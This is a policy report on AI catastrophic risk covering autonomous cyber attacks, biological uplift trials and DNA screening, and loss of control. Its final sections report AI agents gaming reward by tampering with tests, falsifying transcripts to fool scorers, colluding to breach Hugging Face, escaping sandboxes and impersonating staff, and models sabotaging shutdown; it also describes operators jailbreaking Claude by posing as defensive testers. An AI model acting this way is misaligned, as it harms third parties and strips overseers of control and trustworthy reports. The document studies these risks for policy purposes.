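The models received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond to alarms. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, and one of the standard Windows protections was off too. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems directly, although AISI had intended them to have to break in first. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. Old systems would probably have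 made the attack easier.

The lack of defenders seems to be the most important of these gaps. In the April test, AISI did not penalise a model for setting off alerts, so the test gave it no incentive to avoid them. An attentive security team would have most of a day to notice a 15-hour attack, but an attacker would have about 60 hours in an office that nobody monitors from Friday evening to Monday morning.

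AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve them. Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. But he doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

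OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about its own model, GPT-6 Astra, which on 1 September 2026 it named its first "Critical" model, the higher of two levels for cyber risk in its safety framework. A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy fits the second criterion for Critical well but does not test the first, which concerns real critical systems.

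### Deliberate attacks with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them. They told the model it was doing defensive tests for a security firm and split the work into pieces that looked harmless.

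Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while humans made four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude also exaggerated its findings and reported passwords that did not work, so the operators still had to check its results. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic published too little technical evidence to verify the account. If the account is accurate, those few human decisions would probably count as meaningful supervision, so a destructive attack of this kind could fall outside the American state definitions.

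A year later, such methods were available to ordinary criminals. The NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use software, made for security testers, that connects a model to standard hacking tools and lets it plan, read the results and try again. The software exploits old weaknesses and gives attackers only what they could already get, but it works fast, costs little and can run continuously. At present it is also noisy and therefore easy to detect.

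In late November an attack disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. The department took online services down as a precaution, but payments continued and it found no evidence of stolen customer data. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attack was "AI-enabled". His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this. Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or run the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

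Burnham also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026) and Head Topics' *Andy Burnham Pushes G-20 AI Accord Amid Rising Cyber Threats* both report this comparison, but neither gives the number of attacks. The comparison would mean less if there were few reports in those six months. Victims also cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI, and may be more likely to suspect it when such attacks are often in the news. The rise is probably real, given what the NCSC had already observed, but its size is uncertain.

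People can also suspect a cyber attack when there has been none. In November 2026 a series of technical failures in the United States halted air travel and interrupted some banking services at JPMorgan Chase. The country's top homeland security official said that the failures had nothing to do with cyber attacks and blamed ageing computer systems.

### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

The most expensive cyber attack on record did not involve AI. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software, known as NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. The software spread by itself to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, ten times the threshold in the American state laws. But much of that was lost business, and the laws count only damage to or loss of property. A court might therefore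 find a much smaller amount.

Ordinary cyber crime costs far more than NotPetya did. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), which includes spending on defence. If AI raised that total by a tenth, the extra $50 billion a year would equal the cost of five NotPetya attacks. The increase could come entirely from incidents too small to count as catastrophic under the state laws.

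A single attack can usually cause losses on that scale only if many victims fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their computers to an attack in a given year. If they fail independently, about ten lose their computers each year, and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. If all 1,000 depend on one program with the same flaw, the average may still be ten a year, but it could come from a 1% chance that every hospital fails at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which showed how many organisations can depend on one product.

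AI could make such failures more likely by finding flaws in software that everyone uses. It could also attack thousands of differently built networks at the same time, which human hackers have never had enough people to do. A thousand successful runs like those on Zero Energy would cost about $168,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, so money would not be the obstacle. But real networks vary more than copies of a test range, and a company that noticed 1,000 attacks from its model would presumably cut off the account.

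Physical damage is harder to cause and harder to repair. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours, partly because they could operate the substation switches by hand. An attack that destroyed large transformers would be much worse, since a replacement can take more than a year to arrive. The attacker would need to know how a particular plant works and get past mechanical safety devices that no computer controls. Cooling Tower tests some of these skills, but three successes on a simulation are weak evidence about a real power station.

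Much of the harm depends on how long recovery takes. After NotPetya, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. This was possible because an office in Ghana had lost power during the attack, so its copy of a crucial directory survived. A hospital or water company might have no surviving copy. Most hospitals can cope for a day with paper records, but a month without working computers would probably kill patients.

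Attackers' motives have also limited the damage so far. Criminals want a victim who can pay, spies prefer to stay hidden, and governments that could disable another country's power grid have reason to fear retaliation. AI may matter most if it gives similar abilities to groups without these reasons to hold back. The NCSC expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* stresses that this is a forecast. Criminals use ransomware for extortion, which works only if the victim can recover.

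### Faster discovery, slow repair

The same models help defenders. In August 2026 the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. OpenAI, which had paid for Calif's audit, believes that AI found the flaws before any attacker did, according to KSL's *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw*.

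Calif reported the flaws privately, and PHP's developers spent about two months preparing a fix. On 20 October Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. The developers brought the release forward to the next day, but by then someone had posted code that purportedly exploited the flaws. Governments in several countries took websites offline. The Hindustan Times headline *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* describes attacks as already under way, but the article quotes the PHP Foundation's director as saying there was no evidence of working exploits.

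The good outcome depended on luck. *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that another firm, Wiz, had independently found the same flaws within weeks, also with the help of AI. A criminal group with similar models might have done the same and told nobody. As more people use AI to search for flaws, it becomes more likely that several will find the same one, so developers can no longer assume that a flaw will stay secret while they take two months to fix it.

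AI can write repairs too. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted across 63 challenges, and patched 43. British pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. But someone still has to install each repair without breaking anything, and some hospital equipment and factory controllers run software that nobody maintains any more. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours, but the British government has admitted it cannot meet its target of protecting all public bodies from known flaws by 2030.

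David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. One longer-term advantage for defenders is that software companies can run the best models on their code before anyone else sees it. If this became routine, new programs would be released with fewer flaws. The danger is greatest during the transition, when models can already search decades of old code and most of its users are still slow to update.

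### Restricting access to the strongest models

Developers can help defenders through that period by giving them the best models first. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, many of them makers of important software. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, but with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests. It said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

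Checking who the customer is can stop attackers that checking each request may miss. The GTG-1002 operators got around Claude's refusals by making every request look innocent, which would have helped them much less if Anthropic had first required proof that they worked for a real security firm. But many defenders would struggle to pass the same checks. PHP depends partly on volunteers, and a small town's water company may have no security staff to apply for access.

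Restrictions also lose their effect as other models catch up. The NCSC reports that attackers already use cheap open-weight models and buy access to commercial ones from illegal resellers, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Anterola and colleagues try to quantify the benefit of restriction by setting the harm from a publicly available model at 1 and giving a model with restricted access a lower value. They admit that this lower value has the weakest evidence in their calculation, so nobody can yet say whether restricting access prevents most of the harm or only a little.

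For now, the companies largely make the decision themselves, and their rules differ. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much extra harm a model is expected to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold, although the company continued to test for the risk. A model that OpenAI's framework would require it to restrict might therefore trigger no fixed duty at a competitor.

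### Rules for software and infrastructure

Governments can also require safer software, which helps against attackers whether or not they use AI. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital components sold in the EU. From December 2027, manufacturers must design these products securely, sell them without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where appropriate, the updates must install automatically, which reduces delays in patching. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

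Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. On the public evidence, this duty would not have applied to the PHP flaws, because nobody was known to be exploiting them when the fix came out. The Act is also lenient on free software, since heavy duties might drive volunteers away. A foundation that supports such software has lighter obligations, and authorities cannot fine it. A company that builds PHP into a product it sells is responsible for the whole product, but the Act cannot make the owner of an old website install an update.

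Infrastructure rules apply to some of those owners. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, organisations in sectors such as energy, health and water must manage their cyber risks, keep backups, plan for recovery and report significant incidents within 24 hours. The United States has mandatory security standards for its high-voltage grid but much weaker ones for water. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the requirement after several states and industry associations sued.

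Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is before the House of Lords, would strengthen the country's rules, and ministers are considering adding a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that this duty might fall only on operators of essential services and not on AI companies. An operator can report that its systems failed, but it often can't tell which model an attacker used or whether the same account is being used to attack anyone else. The AI company may be able to see both in its records, unless the attacker ran an open-weight model on their own machines.

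## Biological and chemical weapons

A contagious disease can keep spreading without further action by whoever released it. If each patient infects two more people, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. A few people could therefore cause a very large number of deaths, which is the main reason regulators rank biological weapons among their top concerns. Governments have reason to worry about a disease that kills millions, whether or not a pandemic could cause human extinction.

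Unlike pathogens, chemical agents do not reproduce, so the number of victims depends on how much of a substance attackers can make and how many people they can expose to it. Laws and company policies usually put chemical and biological weapons in one category, but most research on AI's role in such weapons concerns biology.

Attacks with biological or chemical weapons have been rare. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. The work is evidently hard even for a well-funded group, though the cult had no expert it could consult whenever something went wrong.

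### The barriers an attacker faces

Someone who wants to cause mass deaths with a biological or chemical weapon must know what to do, obtain materials, carry out delicate laboratory work and release the result so that it reaches many people. As in a cyber attack, every step has to work. Advice from an AI helps most directly with knowledge. It may also help with planning and with the laboratory work, for instance by suggesting why an experiment failed. It cannot supply the materials, so governments concentrate many of their controls on them.

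AI probably affects intent least, but rare intent becomes more dangerous as more people acquire the means. Suppose one person in a million wants to start a pandemic. If 30,000 people have the necessary skills, there is about a 3% chance that any of them wants to. If AI gave three million people the same skills, about three of them would want to. This calculation assumes that skill and intent are unrelated, but years of training probably filter out some dangerous people, because supervisors and colleagues get to know them. Someone who learned from a chatbot would skip that scrutiny.

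### A laboratory trial with novices

By early 2025, AI models were scoring very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). But a written test can't show whether a beginner could use such help in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.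 Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

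The AI group usually did better on smaller measures. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI modestly reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, which is a reason to give it less weight than the main comparison.

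The trial was also too small, given how few participants succeeded. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that with success rates near 6%, one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The result is good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

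The trial's conditions were easier than an attacker's in some ways and harder in others. Participants had an equipped laboratory stocked with the materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask another person for technical help and could not study between sessions.

### Newer models and more experienced users

Over the weeks, participants who had AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This might suggest that novices lacked practical skill, which a video can demonstrate but text cannot.

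*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with chatbots for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND. It found that the models often gave wrong advice. Some participants failed at least partly because a chatbot had told them to use the wrong materials, which greater dexterity would not have fixed. Models from 2026 answered the same kinds of question more accurately. The trial may therefore understate what a novice could do today, although a novice with better advice would still have much to do to complete an experiment.

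Novices using AI models also did worse than the models did alone. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% with no human involved. Scale Labs, which ran the study of novices, found that novices with AI beat trained experts on several written tests, and that the models' refusals did not seem to hinder them much. Uplift could rise without any new model if people learned to ask better questions and trust the better answers.

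None of this measures uplift for experts. Hong and colleagues suggest that a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, which their participants often could not do. An expert has less to learn, but is also much closer to being able to make a weapon, so a small improvement might matter more. Poor results among undergraduates are therefore weak evidence about how much AI would help a state laboratory or a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

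### How long will hands-on skill protect us?

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that the hard part of getting an experiment to work is the know-how people pick up through repetition and mentorship. Published protocols have existed for decades. She compares biology to plumbing or surgery, and even moving liquid with a pipette can take a student more than 50 attempts to get right. On this view, AI speeds up access to instructions, which was already the easy part.

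In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They don't deny that experience helps, but they object that security planners rely on a barrier that a determined beginner could overcome.

The trial offers some evidence for each side. Growing cells was thought to depend on mentorship, but more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the full set of core tasks. The disagreement therefore depends on which skills the easiest dangerous route requires, and specialists can't settle that in public because a precise answer would help an attacker.

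Automation may make manual laboratory skill less important. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks launched a service that lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get a price for having robots carry it out. Such tools are marginal for now. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* cites a survey of 300 industry leaders in which just 1% saw AI delivering value in the wet lab. If robots did take over the delicate work, customers would not need the skill to do it themselves, but the company running the robots would see every order and could refuse suspicious ones.

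### What the developers have concluded

Although this dispute is unresolved, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

OpenAI has applied its "High" rating for biological and chemical risk since July 2025, beginning with ChatGPT agent. The rating describes a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said at the time that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but was applying the rating as a precaution. The "Critical" level includes models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat.

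Anthropic draws a similar line between known and novel weapons, and treats its 2026 models as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model still fell short of the novel-weapons threshold.

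These ratings are compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues asked whether the data showed an effect, while the companies asked whether they could rule one out, which they can't do with a trial that would probably have missed a doubling of the odds. Precaution seems reasonable here, since a mistaken "High" rating would block some requests from honest biologists.

As with cyber attacks, each company decides for itself what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help. Anterola and colleagues tried to replace these words with a common number, but found the public evidence on biology too limited to support one. Company safeguards offer little protection with open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

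### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs physical materials. Biologists routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, so those suppliers have a chance to stop a dangerous order, whether or not AI was involved. The supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

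Many suppliers screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, himself a supplier, asks for binding rules in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. His company would gain from a law that put the same costs on its competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

American policy has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal research funding under President Biden, which a 2025 executive order then set aside. The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

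- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with tools that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- The benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
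- Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

This policy does not require privately funded companies or individuals to buy from certified suppliers. Many suppliers will presumably screen all customers once they have paid for a screening system, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that biosecurity researchers welcomed the change but noted vague terms and other ways to obtain dangerous material. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part in time.

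Congress could close the funding gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. Both bills will lapse if they do not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the sponsors to merge them for the next Congress. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting compulsory screening. AI companies can easily support this because the costs fall mainly on DNA suppliers.

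Britain published guidance on screening DNA orders in October 2024, but suppliers follow it voluntarily. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which won't be binding until the European Parliament and the member states approve it. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so a customer turned away in one country may find a seller in another. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet them.

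Even widespread screening would leave gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a 2030 goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of suppliers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. An attacker would look for the remaining suppliers, so they also want policies and disclosures to leave it unclear which suppliers might let an order through.

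AI could weaken the screening itself. Databases work well when a threat resembles something already in them, but Gammack warns that AI can help design sequences that keep a dangerous function while looking unfamiliar. Suppliers will then need software that predicts what a sequence does as well as checking what it resembles.

The comparable controls for chemicals are older. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare facilities that handle listed chemicals and admit international inspectors. Biology has no such inspection system, but governments can restrict the riskiest research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the policy the White House used to do this in July 2026. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, considers DNA screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would save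 lives in a natural pandemic too.

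## Loss of control over AI systems

An AI agent pursuing the job it was given can do damage that neither its developer nor its user wanted, whereas weapons and most hacking need a person who intends the harm.

In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control in much the same terms as the EU's Code of Practice, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This definition covers failures that vary widely in seriousness. Some agents exceed their task by doing something their operators forbade or never thought of, but stop when somebody ends the run. More seriously, an agent may resist being stopped, for instance by disabling the program that would shut it down. The worst case is an agent that people cannot stop because it runs on machines they can't find or don't dare to switch off. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns agents that exceeded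 their tasks.

### How an agent comes to break its instructions

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. For example, developers who want working software may reward code that passes a set of tests, but the model can also pass by altering the tests.

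Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task passes 30% of the time, while tampering with the tests passes 90% of the time. If a checker catches half the tampering and gives it no reward, tampering is still rewarded 45% of the time, so training favours it. The checker would have to catch more than two-thirds of the tampering before honest attempts were rewarded more often. Punishing the tampering it catches would help, but would also favour whatever kind of cheating it misses.

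Gold (2026) reports in *What went wrong* that every frontier model Britain's AISI had recently tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor she interviewed, says that models consider consequences only if developers train them to. By analogy, someone who must find $10 million by the end of the day could meet that goal by breaking into a bank vault.

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it had to reach always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the far right. Reaching the coin and running to the far right had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers could not tell from the score which goal the agent had learned.

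Such a flaw makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but an agent with a command line, a network connection and several days to work can act on it. Longer tasks also give the agent more chances to get stuck. When stuck, it can report failure, which usually earns no reward, or look for another route, which its instructions may forbid even though the computer system allows it.

Operators then have to notice the problem, which is hard when thousands of agents each produce a record longer than anyone will read. If they do notice, they must end the run, cancel any passwords the agent has taken, repair the damage and retrain the model. Any of these steps can fail, and retraining may only teach the model to hide the behaviour better. An agent also can't finish its task once somebody switches it off, so training it to complete tasks might lead it to resist shutdown, even without anything like a fear of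 death.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It kept each agent in a sandbox, a confined test environment, but left a connection to Artifactory, a store of software packages, so that the agents could install tools. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw didn't offer a way in.

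OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise began leaving messages for other agents in Artifactory's cache. About 1,200 agents eventually used the cache this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which would have let any of them pass. But they believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route, so they spent days looking for ways to make a stolen flag seem legitimate. OpenAI had not switched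 on any such check.

The agents organised themselves to do it. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might teach the group something, sometimes after a "recruiter" had pressed them to volunteer.

This work led to the attack. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs there would reveal how the scorer worked. The next day they uploaded a malicious dataset, ran their own code on the company's servers and moved further into its network. About 700 agents took part, and at least one refused. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in. In their reasoning, the agents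 acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave more weight to helping the group.

Some agents also falsified their records, in about 7% of the transcripts, by logging one command when they had run another. These were small tests, and where the agents explained themselves, they meant to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out better forgeries that they missed, partly because they had to search the transcripts with AI tools that were often unreliable.

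The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They exposed a limited amount of private data and copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* reports that Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

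OpenAI had chances to catch the problem much earlier. The dates below come from Wijk and colleagues, IBTimes UK, OpenAI's technical report and *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training use Artifactory to send each other messages |
| Mid-June | Agents share answers on an obscure German wiki; a day after OpenAI finds out, their activity drops sharply |
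| 26 June | A model gains administrator access to Artifactory |
| Early July | Agents compromise Artifactory and cause an outage |
| 8 July | The main message board starts |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects unusual activity and connects it to the attack |
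| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed several of them or failed to act on them. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, makes a similar allegation. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later. OpenAI didn't stop the attack. Activity fell on 12 July because many of the runs ended, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that.

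### The other incidents of 2026

Anthropic's incidents began with a miscommunication that left Claude models connected to the internet during cybersecurity tests, according to ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations. In July Anthropic disclosed that the models had breached three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and then read a user's personal information on an outside system.

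These cases are weaker evidence of misaligned behaviour than the attack on Hugging Face because the models mistook the companies they attacked for part of a simulation. Even so, one business lost its records.

In June an OpenAI agent reportedly got into non-public data held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Denar's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), apparently describing the same case, adds that the agent wrote files to an internal government server. The harm is still unclear, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a forensic investigation into whether other government systems were affected.

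AISI's test results are more informative in one respect, because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes one agent that invented false identities to plant malware.

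On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, had told them to find the official answers to FrontierMath problems that did not exist, and never to give up. In three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Some agents posed as Epoch employees. Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff.

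Trajectory Labs then gave the agents a local copy of the site, but several looked for ways back to the real one. When the testers blocked direct connections, one agent reached the real site through an outside service that reads web pages. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three such events in October and says that the agents obtained no private data. According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not verified this. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

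Two other cases from the autumn did no known damage. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hostile instructions hidden in text. In October the AI developer Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so this claim needs independent confirmation.

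Nobody knows how many such incidents there have been. California's attorney general says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of them presumably trivial. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with 10.5 at the previous peak in March. That window includes the weeks when Hugging Face was in the news, and the publicity may have led to more reports.

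### Have AI systems resisted being stopped?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments, most of them older. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of simple problems, then warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test they did so up to 97% of the time.

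Google DeepMind researchers found that, in an earlier version of the experiment, models complied once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. Confusion about which instruction mattered more may therefore explain much of the sabotage, but a shutdown mechanism that works only when instructions are carefully worded is still unreliable.

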